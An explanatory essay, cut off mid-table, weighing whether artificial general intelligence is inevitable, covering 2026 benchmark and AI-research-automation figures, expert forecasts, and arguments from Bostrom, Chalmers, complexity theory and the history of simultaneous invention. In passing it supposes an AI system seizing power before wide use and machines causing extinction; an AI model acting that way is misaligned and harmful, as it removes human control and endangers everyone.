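# Would artificial general intelligence inevitably be built, and what would a world run mostly by software minds be like?

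## What is being asked, and where AI stands in late 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do, at least as well as they do it. Cognitive work includes most of what people do at a desk, from bookkeeping to physics, but not physical labor such as carrying bricks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies want to build AGI, and some people in and around the field think somebody is bound to succeed, whatever everyone else would prefer. Are they right? If so, what would the world be like once software did most of the work and made most of the decisions?

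There are other definitions of AGI, so people can agree on what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by Caporal (2026) in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests for AI systems, defines it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that did every existing office job well, but needed a million examples to learn a new one, would meet OpenAI's definition but not ARC Prize's.

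A software mind is any AI system or brain emulation that does the work of a mind on a computer. The term does not imply that the software is conscious. Writers who think it has, or may have, experiences of its own call it a digital mind. A brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Nobody has emulated a human brain. A working emulation of a bookkeeper would remember her schooling and could do her accounts.

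### Possible, built, used, in charge

People who say AGI is "coming" are usually making four claims: that some physical machine could meet the definition of AGI, that people will build it, that they will use it widely, and that software will end up making most of the important decisions in the economy and the state.

Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the next. The human brain is a physical object that does cognitive work, which is a decent reason to think that a machine could do it too, but this doesn't give us reason to think that anyone will pay for the machine. Even if someone builds it, people may not use it. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) conjectures that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide unless development effectively ceases, but he adds that obtaining a capability does not imply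 that anyone will use it. People can also use a machine widely without giving it control. Airlines, for example, rely on autopilots but still put a captain in charge.

Someone who gives each of the four claims a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the last about a 66% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is far from inevitable. But the steps need not come in that order. A system that seized power could end up running things before it was widely used, and that route needs a separate estimate.

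Writers on AI's inevitability do not always mean the same thing by it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe a camp of "transformationalists", who hold that continued AI development will profoundly change society. That claim is about the inevitability of AI's effects. Whether AGI must be built is a separate question, and someone arguing about effects can easily assume that it must.

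### Four meanings of "inevitable"

The word itself needs the same care, because people use it in at least four senses:

- Certain. AGI has a probability of 100%, or so close to it that nobody need plan for anything else.
- Sure to happen whatever anyone chooses. Laws, treaties and changes of heart might alter who builds AGI, or when, but they cannot alter whether somebody does.
- Very likely unless something stops it. The something could be a law, a war or a technical obstacle that nobody gets past.
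- Likely eventually, with an open date. It might take five years or three hundred.

A diplomat might think that a treaty against AGI would work for as long as the major powers enforced it, but that no treaty has much chance of lasting three centuries and a single lapse would be enough. She therefore gives a 90% chance that somebody will eventually build AGI, though she won't name a decade. She still denies that it will be built no matter what anyone chooses, because she thinks it will happen only if governments at some point choose to stop enforcing the treaty. Her 90% is a prediction about those choices. She also has a reason to sign the treaty, since it would at least delay AGI and might, with a one in ten chance, prevent it. Someone who thought that choices could not affect the outcome would see much less reason to sign.

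There is nothing odd about being confident of the far future and vague about the near one. Bostrom's illustration is a traveller: it may be very hard to say where she will be an hour after setting out, and easy to say that after five hours she will have arrived. (She could still turn back.)

Fisher and Severini find both bold and modest claims among the transformationalists. In 1983 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, declared that a technological "singularity" was inevitable, meaning a point past which machine intelligence would change human affairs beyond recognition. He granted that nobody could yet predict the process that would bring it about. The inventor Ray Kurzweil calls it our "destiny". Bostrom is more modest. He says a comparable transformation depends on current trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and he thinks both are likely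 but not guaranteed.

That modest position amounts to "very likely unless something stops it", which isn't very informative without an estimate of how likely something is to stop it. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, so developers can evidently stop for a while, but the chance of a permanent stop is much harder to judge.

### How near AGI is

Some executives think AGI already exists. Soon after OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that for him personally "I do think we're there". The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man offered a definition or a test.

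ARC Prize's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize reported two scores for Astra, which differ because of the harness, the software that sits between the model and the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carried forward only the notes that Astra selected. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories, using features that OpenAI had designed for the purpose.

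Memory evidently matters a great deal, since Astra still scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". Much of the early coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but as TNW explained in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still far higher than Sol's score.

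Astra also learned quickly, needing fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels under the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It still does not call Astra AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, for the good reason that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, where Astra still falls well short.

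Another kind of evidence is how much AI research is now done by AI systems, which matters because AI that speeds up AI research could bring AGI closer. Outsiders know little about this. Anthropic pointed out in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is accelerating its own development, and that measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) for every workday of human labour. As eWeek pointed out in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026), that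 ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic uses an index to measure AI involvement in its own research and development, from none to full autonomy. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude at least "collaborates" in more than 90% of the work, doing large chunks under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works fully autonomously.

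Both sets of numbers are self-reported and come from records that only the companies hold. Anthropic's records included Slack messages, as Mint noted in *AI's role in building AI surging*. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, and it concedes that it is uncertain how the easiest things to count, such as lines of code, relate to research progress. Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

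METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has criticised similar evidence from Anthropic. It judged that the company's risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion. It also found a survey of model use to be little evidence either way, because of its small sample, its framing and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The review came before the index and does not cover it. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it entirely, so a company's own evidence may understate AI's effects as well as overstate them.

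On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The proof is more than 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Inc. Russia reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of independent technical checks by 27 November, with all the main ones successful, but that mathematicians had yet to digest the result and the Clay Institute had not recognised it.

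If the proof stands, it is hard to keep arguing that AI systems lack the intellectual power for AGI, though they may still lack other things. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) stresses that humans still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies behind the month's results. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because software can check a proof, whereas experiments in chemistry and biology can't be rushed. In a post reported in Raj's *Superintelligence is arriving* (2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, argues that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", which he takes as a sign that little is left to do. But engineers and lawyers rely heavily on know-how, and a system without it cannot yet do nearly all cognitive work.

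Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia. Sam Altman of OpenAI told an audience in December that he expected progress to accelerate again in 2027, as Business Standard reported in *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). People in their positions see unreleased models before outsiders do, but they also have a large stake in whether AGI is built.

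### What forecasters expect

Forecasters outside the laboratories expect a longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction. In April and May 2026 it asked them how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median answer of 80% for both the experts and the superforecasters. If the panel does come to agree, the median expert expects this to happen in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

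Those dates assume that the agreement happens at all. Multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though medians taken from different people do not combine exactly. These chances are far lower than Legg's 65% by 2028, and the gap isn't new. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about.

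There is reason to think the panel underestimated how fast AI would progress. It answered before Astra and the Riemann proof. In 2025 its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If the proof holds, that has happened fourteen years before that date. The median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026 an AI model would be able to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

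Fast progress on tests does not settle when AGI will arrive, however. Epoch AI notes in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that someone can expect AGI late just because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, and gives Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, as an example. Individual forecasts also change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

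None of this makes AGI certain in the eyes of informed people. A 20% chance of something else is too large for that, but what the something else is takes some working out. For this question the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote to the same article sets a different bar, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which adds some doubt about what panelists had in mind.)

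The 20% therefore covers several kinds of future. Perhaps nobody ever works out how to build AGI, or governments forbid it, or a war ends the research. Perhaps it arrives in 2110. It might exist by 2080 but cost ten times as much as a human worker, or belong to an army that never sells it. It might even be on sale everywhere while the panelists still disagree about whether it qualifies. Because people have built AGI in several of these futures, the 20% is not the probability that AGI is impossible, that humanity will decide against it, or that nobody will ever build it. Nor does it mean that one expert in five expects no AGI. The 80% may also include some futures in which most panelists agree that AGI exists but are wrong.

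This kind of question has led to a mistake before. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise an earlier report from the same panel after a critic writing as titotal showed that it had misread a forecast of what panelists would say.

The 80% figure also doesn't show which sense of "inevitable" applies, except that it rules out "certain". A forecaster could answer 80% because they believe that no human choice could prevent AGI, but that the science might prove too hard. Another could give the same answer because they believe that governments could prevent it quite easily but probably won't. These two forecasters disagree about nearly everything that matters for whether AGI is inevitable, and we could only learn this from their reasons.

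## The claim that every possible capability is eventually obtained

One reason for expecting AGI is that people eventually find a way to do almost everything that can be done. This reason doesn't depend on any particular company or method. Bostrom stated the idea carefully in 2009 as the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...".

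The conjecture depends heavily on its qualifiers. Bostrom calls a technology "possible" if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. He doesn't define "important basic capability", but he does distinguish a capability from the technology that provides it. Crossing an ocean by air is a capability, and an airship is one way to get it. The conjecture can be true even if nobody builds another passenger airship, because aeroplanes provide the same capability. "Important" presumably rules out things that nobody would bother to do, such as engraving a portrait on every grain of sand in the Sahara. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry, *Technological completion conjecture*, omits "important" and "basic" and covers every capability that physics allows. That is a much stronger claim, and the sand portraits are enough to make claims like it look doubtful.

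Bostrom doesn't define "effectively cease" either. The word "effectively" suggests that work by a few hobbyists would not count as continued development. More importantly, the condition applies to research as a whole. If governments banned AI research while medicine, physics and chip-making carried on, development would not have ceased, and the conjecture would still imply that someone will build AGI.

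Bostrom thinks research priorities affect when a capability arrives but not whether it does. People may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route. Modern AI is partly an example, since graphics chips developed for video games turned out to be good at training neural networks. Or better instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort succeeds. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a box, where the way you pour decides where the first piles form, but the box still fills up if you keep pouring.

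Sand, however, falls into the corners of a box by itself, while researchers need somebody to fund their work, or at least allow it. A government might manage to block one capability while others are developed. The analogy can't show whether such restrictions would last, which is a question about history and politics.

Bostrom himself describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that it stays out of reach however long people work on it. Or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, even as they develop others. He adds that someone can like the general idea without thinking the conjecture is strictly true, and can then look for the exceptions. He also offers a milder version, that humanity obtains *most* of the important basic capabilities in the long run. It is easier to believe but much less useful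 here, because AGI could be one of the exceptions.

Bostrom warns that even the full conjecture is about obtaining capabilities, not using them. If a laboratory built one AGI, tested it and switched it off for good, that would satisfy the conjecture.

### Four kinds of future

How likely is it that development continues? Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families, and the condition fares differently in each.

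The first is extinction, which would end human research. Bostrom cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries, and the astronomer Martin Rees, who put its chance of surviving the twenty-first century at no better than 50%. Bostrom notes that people who think the risk is severe may be more likely to write books about it. These numbers can't simply be subtracted from the probability of AGI, because Bostrom counts superintelligent machines among the possible causes of extinction, and in that case AGI would already have been built.

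In the second family, recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, and research stops and restarts with it. Bostrom doubts that this could go on indefinitely, because civilisation would have to stay within a narrow band, neither advancing beyond it nor dying out. If each cycle had a 5% chance of being the last, the chance of the pattern surviving fifty cycles would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and it would keep shrinking with each further cycle. The pattern could last forever only if the chance of it ending fell towards zero quickly enough. But it might end in extinction, so this doesn't show that AGI always gets built.

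The third family is a plateau, in which technology either stays near its present level or rises for a while and then levels off permanently, before it has radically changed the human condition. People survive, but the claim's condition still fails. Bostrom thinks a plateau is unlikely because he sees no physical law that would cause one, and because people will get through even a long series of feasible steps given enough time. The obstacle would have to be something like a system so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. It would also have to block every route to radical change, including AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

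Humanity might also choose a plateau. Bostrom replies that enough people would have to want it, no country or underground movement could keep advancing, and the decision would have to hold for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it, perhaps through universal surveillance or mind control, might change human life so much that the result no longer counted as a plateau. In a shorter essay with the same title, Bostrom is less dismissive of a plateau under a "singleton", a world order with a single independent agent at the top. Countries that stopped growing in the past faced rivals that kept going and could eventually invade them or force them to reform, but a singleton would have no such rivals.

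These are good arguments against a general plateau, but they are weaker as arguments for AGI. A world could have thousand-year lifespans and colonies on Mars and still not have AGI, if AGI alone stayed forbidden or proved too hard, because of a complexity barrier, for example.

Bostrom's last family of scenarios is posthumanity, in which technological or economic development radically changes the human condition. AGI is an obvious way for this to happen, but much longer lives could also qualify, so even posthumanity does not guarantee AGI.

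### The argument applied to AGI

Bostrom states the conjecture for capabilities in general. Applied to AGI, it gives this argument:

1. Some possible technology would provide AGI.
2. AGI is an important basic capability.
3. Scientific and technological development will not effectively cease.
4. If development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology would provide.
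5. So people will obtain AGI.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

The first premise is strong if "possible" only means consistent with physics, because human brains already do cognitive work. The second is less secure than it looks, because AGI is certainly important but may not be basic. It may be better described as a bundle of capabilities, such as translating, proving theorems and running a company, which people could obtain in separate systems and never combine. I would not put much weight on this objection, since a collection of systems that covered nearly all cognitive work would be so close to AGI that the difference might hardly matter. But it does show that the undefined terms leave a lot of room for interpretation.

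The third premise depends on the families of futures above. Because development has to last until AGI arrives, the premise also depends on how long that takes, which nobody knows.

The fourth premise is the conjecture itself, and AGI is a hard case for it. People have little reason to suppress most capabilities, but some want to suppress AGI because they think it could kill everyone. If they succeeded permanently while other research went on, AGI would be an exception of Bostrom's second kind. He would presumably reply that general progress keeps making AGI easier to build, so a ban has to stop smaller and smaller efforts. That is a serious problem for a ban, but it doesn't prove that every ban must fail.

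The conclusion also comes without a date. It is equally consistent with AGI arriving in 2030 or in the year 12,000, so it is of little use to someone deciding whether a fifty-year delay is feasible.

For the same reason, it is hard to see what observation could refute it. If AGI has not arrived by 2500, a defender can say that it is still coming. If civilisation collapses for good, development has ceased and the conjecture no longer applies. If somebody proves that AGI is physically impossible, then no possible technology would have provided it, and the conjecture still stands. Bostrom is right that the conjecture isn't a tautology, because it could be false, but nobody living in a world where it was false could be sure of that. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from how other technologies have fared.

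### Chalmers's argument, which has a timescale

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offers an argument that is easier to test. He uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that:

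1. People will build AI before long, unless a "defeater" such as a war or a ban gets in the way.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same exception.
3. AI+ will in turn lead to AI++ soon after, again with that exception.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of the two, so it also means within centuries, perhaps with one more century allowed. He chose these periods to be conservative. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, by 2040, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

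Only the first premise bears directly on whether people will build AGI, and Chalmers has two main arguments for it. One is that the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and an emulation that behaved like the brain would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

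One flaw in the argument from evolution is that the evolution of intelligence on Earth is poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Even if it evolved on only one planet in a trillion, anyone wondering how hard it was to evolve would have to live on one of those planets. Carl Shulman and Bostrom made this point in a response to Chalmers's article. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers agreed that such worries were serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. He still saw some evidence that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, because it seems to have evolved separately in animals such as octopuses.

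For the second premise, Chalmers relies on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies. Biological reproduction doesn't because, as he points out, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation also stops qualifying beyond a certain point, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent, although emulations could help people find an extendible method.

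The third premise requires that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never gets much past 21%. Chalmers thinks proportionate gains are plausible but has no proof. Someone who rejects this premise can still expect AGI.

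### What "absent defeaters" leaves

Chalmers used the term "defeater" for anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He mentioned disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war could wreck the necessary industry, people could lose interest in building AI, or governments could forbid it. He thought disinclination and prevention were the most likely defeaters, though he doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely.

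With so many exceptions, part of the argument is close to trivial. Chalmers assumes that people who have the capacity to do something will do it if they are motivated enough and circumstances are reasonably favourable. Once you exclude every case in which motivation or circumstances fall short, it is unsurprising that people go ahead.

The remaining claim, that people will *have* the capacity within centuries, is not trivial. Chalmers does not count everything that prevents AI as a defeater. If the brain worked in a way that no artificial system could reproduce, his first premise would be false, and he couldn't rescue it by calling this a defeater. The boundary is less clear for shortages. Chalmers admits that if AGI needed more energy than people could ever supply, one could say either that they lacked the capacity or that circumstances stopped them from using it.

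Two critics objected to Chalmers's conclusion for opposite reasons. The economist Robin Hanson called it too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to vastly greater intelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that IQ scores had been rising by about three points a decade, which comes to 90 points in 300 years, far less than the gap between a human and a mouse. Arkady Plotnitsky thought the conclusion was too strong, since the brain might be too complex to emulate in time. Chalmers allowed a century to simulate cells and their connections, another for any internal structure that this leaves out, and a third for the body and its surroundings, but conceded that these were rough estimates. His disagreement with Plotnitsky is substantive, so the claim must have some content.

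The philosopher Jesse Prinz's objection matters most for inevitability. He argued that a defeater is predictable. We may be living in a simulation whose creators will shut it down before we can threaten them, or we may destroy ourselves by more ordinary means, such as weapons or environmental damage. Chalmers criticized the simulation argument, but about ordinary self-destruction he wrote "perhaps so, perhaps not" and said he was happy with the limited conclusion.

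Chalmers's conclusion is compatible with Prinz's prediction. Someone could accept Chalmers's whole argument and still think that AGI will probably never exist. A forecast also requires an estimate of how likely the defeaters are, which his argument does not provide.

A permanent, successful ban on AI alone would count as a defeater, which Chalmers's argument allows for, but it would make Bostrom's conjecture false if AGI is an important basic capability. Bostrom therefore claims more about what human choices can't prevent, though Chalmers claims more about timing. Neither shows that AGI will arrive soon whatever people choose.

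### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

Both arguments would be weakened if AGI were possible in principle but hopelessly difficult in practice. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved something like this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They write in the abstract that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI systems built in the short run are "at best decoys".

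A problem is intractable if the computation it requires grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could solve large cases. If the number of steps doubles with each extra bit of input, an input of 300 bits takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. If building AGI is intractable in this sense, it could be one of Bostrom's exceptions, consistent with physics but permanently out of reach.

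The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy sets out the theorem and criticises it. In Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, the problem is as follows. A learner receives examples drawn from a distribution *D*, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. It has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that responds to situations in a human-like way more often than guessing would:

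$$\Pr_{s \sim D_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here *s* is a situation of size *n*, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of those that would be human-like in that situation. If 5 behaviours out of 100 would pass as human, random guessing works 5% of the time, and the program only has to beat 5% by a margin ε(*n*). The margin may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than one divided by some power of *n*. The learner doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than that. These requirements are very weak, so a proof that no efficient learner can meet them would be a striking result.

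The proof links this task to another, Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already have reason to think intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, you receive strings of bits, each labeled yes or no. You know that either some short, efficient program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss, and you have to say which. If you had an efficient learner for the original task, you could run it on the labeled strings and check whether its program beats chance. So if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such learner exists. The result also relies on standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve efficiently. Most experts believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

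Guerzhoy objects that *D* is the distribution of human behaviour in the informal argument, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can efficiently generate, including ones deliberately built to be unlearnable. Human behaviour is much more orderly than those. A person's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. The proof establishes that some functions can't be learned efficiently from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

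He also points out that the mathematics in the proof stays the same if "AGI" is replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, but machines have done it well since 2012.

I find this convincing. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. They might instead look for some part of human behaviour that is provably hard to learn, but Guerzhoy points out that it would have to be an interesting part. For example, no learner can predict the messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but this has no bearing on whether machines can do a person's job. The repaired proof would also have to account for real learning systems' built-in biases towards certain patterns, which can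 make an otherwise hopeless search manageable.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy suggests a reason to doubt such proofs in general, though he doesn't claim to have shown that AGI is learnable. The Earth is a physical system that produced people who use language. If producing them is an intractable problem, then either the standard assumptions of computer science are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened here. The lucky-planet problem applies here too, as Guerzhoy recognises when he mentions selection effects. It also isn't clear that evolution solved the problem in the theorem, since evolution had no sample of human behaviour to learn from.

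No test result can refute the theorem, because it is about how difficulty grows as situations get larger without limit. But recent results make it much harder to believe that human cognitive work is one of the unlearnable cases. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the best models of early 2023 did little better than random guessing on science questions that require extensive reasoning, and that later models outscored PhD-level experts. To meet the theorem's low bar, a model only has to beat chance. GPT-6 Astra has since learned unfamiliar games, using fewer actions on most levels than the median successful human.

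Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that these systems are still decoys, which produce the right outputs without thinking as people do. That may be true, and it matters to cognitive scientists who want to use AI to understand the mind. It matters less for AGI, because a decoy that could do nearly all human cognitive work would be AGI. Such a system also needn't learn everything from examples of human behaviour. A system that writes proofs in Lean can try thousands and learn from the ones the computer accepts, including proofs that no person has written.

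## Whether the history of technology follows a fixed path

People use the history of other technologies to argue about whether AGI is inevitable. Some think this history supports technological determinism, a term that covers two claims: that technology develops along a path that human choices hardly alter, and that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. You can believe either claim without the other. For example, a historian might think that the plough made societies more patriarchal but that its invention wasn't inevitable. Only the first claim bears directly on whether people will build AGI.

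Three founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, have recently made a bold case that technology follows a fixed path. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the route, so people will invent "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. They therefore think AGI is inevitable in the strong sense that no choice can prevent it.

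Inventions depend on earlier inventions. For example, nobody could build a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. This is uncontroversial, but it only rules out some sequences. It doesn't mean that people who can grind lenses will go on to build telescopes.

Barnett and colleagues point out that inventors often come up with the same thing independently at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found that they could extract aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through the solution. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran the first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. AI seems to fit the pattern. By their estimate, the computing power needed for a model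 like GPT-4 only became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Barnett and colleagues also argue that isolated societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, a concept of zero, currency and officials who collected taxes. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and compare this with evolution, which produced very similar eyes in vertebrates and in cephalopods such as the octopus.

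Barnett and colleagues also cite failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing, but Protestantism grew. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s but failed within five years, as the software spread over the internet. They don't count nuclear power as a counterexample, because it has good substitutes, or human cloning, because its benefits would take decades to appear.

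In the last step of their argument, Barnett and colleagues claim that autonomous agents will eventually outcompete tools that assist people, and that any country that refuses them will fall behind. If you give cleaners better vacuums, you still need one person in every room, but if you can build a robot that cleans without help, you can build a thousand and clean a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues think the same holds for virtually every job. They add that full automation is desirable, and end by inviting software engineers to work for them, which is a good reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

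The failures to control printing, industrial machinery and encryption are weak evidence that invention can't be prevented, because all three existed before anyone tried to restrict them. They suggest that it is hard to stop an existing technology from spreading. Even this is sometimes possible, as when China kept silk-making from reaching the West for several centuries, although foreigners had a strong incentive to learn it.

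### What multiple discoveries can show

The argument from simultaneous invention dates back to at least 1922, when the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had apparently made independently. They listed Newton and Leibniz for calculus, Darwin and Wallace for natural selection, and four observers for the discovery of sunspots in 1611.

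But some entries on the list suggest that a discovery people are able to make may go unmade for a very long time. Archimedes and Simon Stevin are both listed for the principle of hydrostatics, though they lived about 1,800 years apart. Gregor Mendel is included because other botanists reached some of his results on heredity in 1900, 35 years after he did. If the second discoverer can be that late, the first could have been too.

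The sociologist Robert Merton went further. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that in 1961 he proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries made independently by more than one person, and that only those made by one person need a special explanation. He cited Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. Merton also cited scientists' anxiety about being first. The historian John Hedley Brooke explains that Merton took this as a sign that single discoveries are multiples that somebody forestalled. Scientists would have little reason to hurry if nobody else were close.

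Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, suggests that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of researchers have turned their attention to the problem. That attention depends partly on choices, such as what governments fund or forbid. So someone could accept Merton's thesis and still think people could avoid a discovery by not looking for it.

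There is also a simpler explanation for multiples, which is chance. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, asked his readers to imagine a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Some apples will attract several hands and others none. For any given apple, the chance that all thousand people miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The psychologist Dean Simonton later developed this kind of model further. In its basic form, the number of times that people make a particular discovery in some period follows a Poisson distribution:

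$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^{k}}{k!}$$

Here *P*(*k*) is the probability that exactly *k* people or teams make the discovery, and *μ* is the average number who do. The distribution arises when many people each have a small and independent chance of success. The results depend heavily on *μ*:

| Average number of discoverers (*μ*) | Nobody | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
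| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

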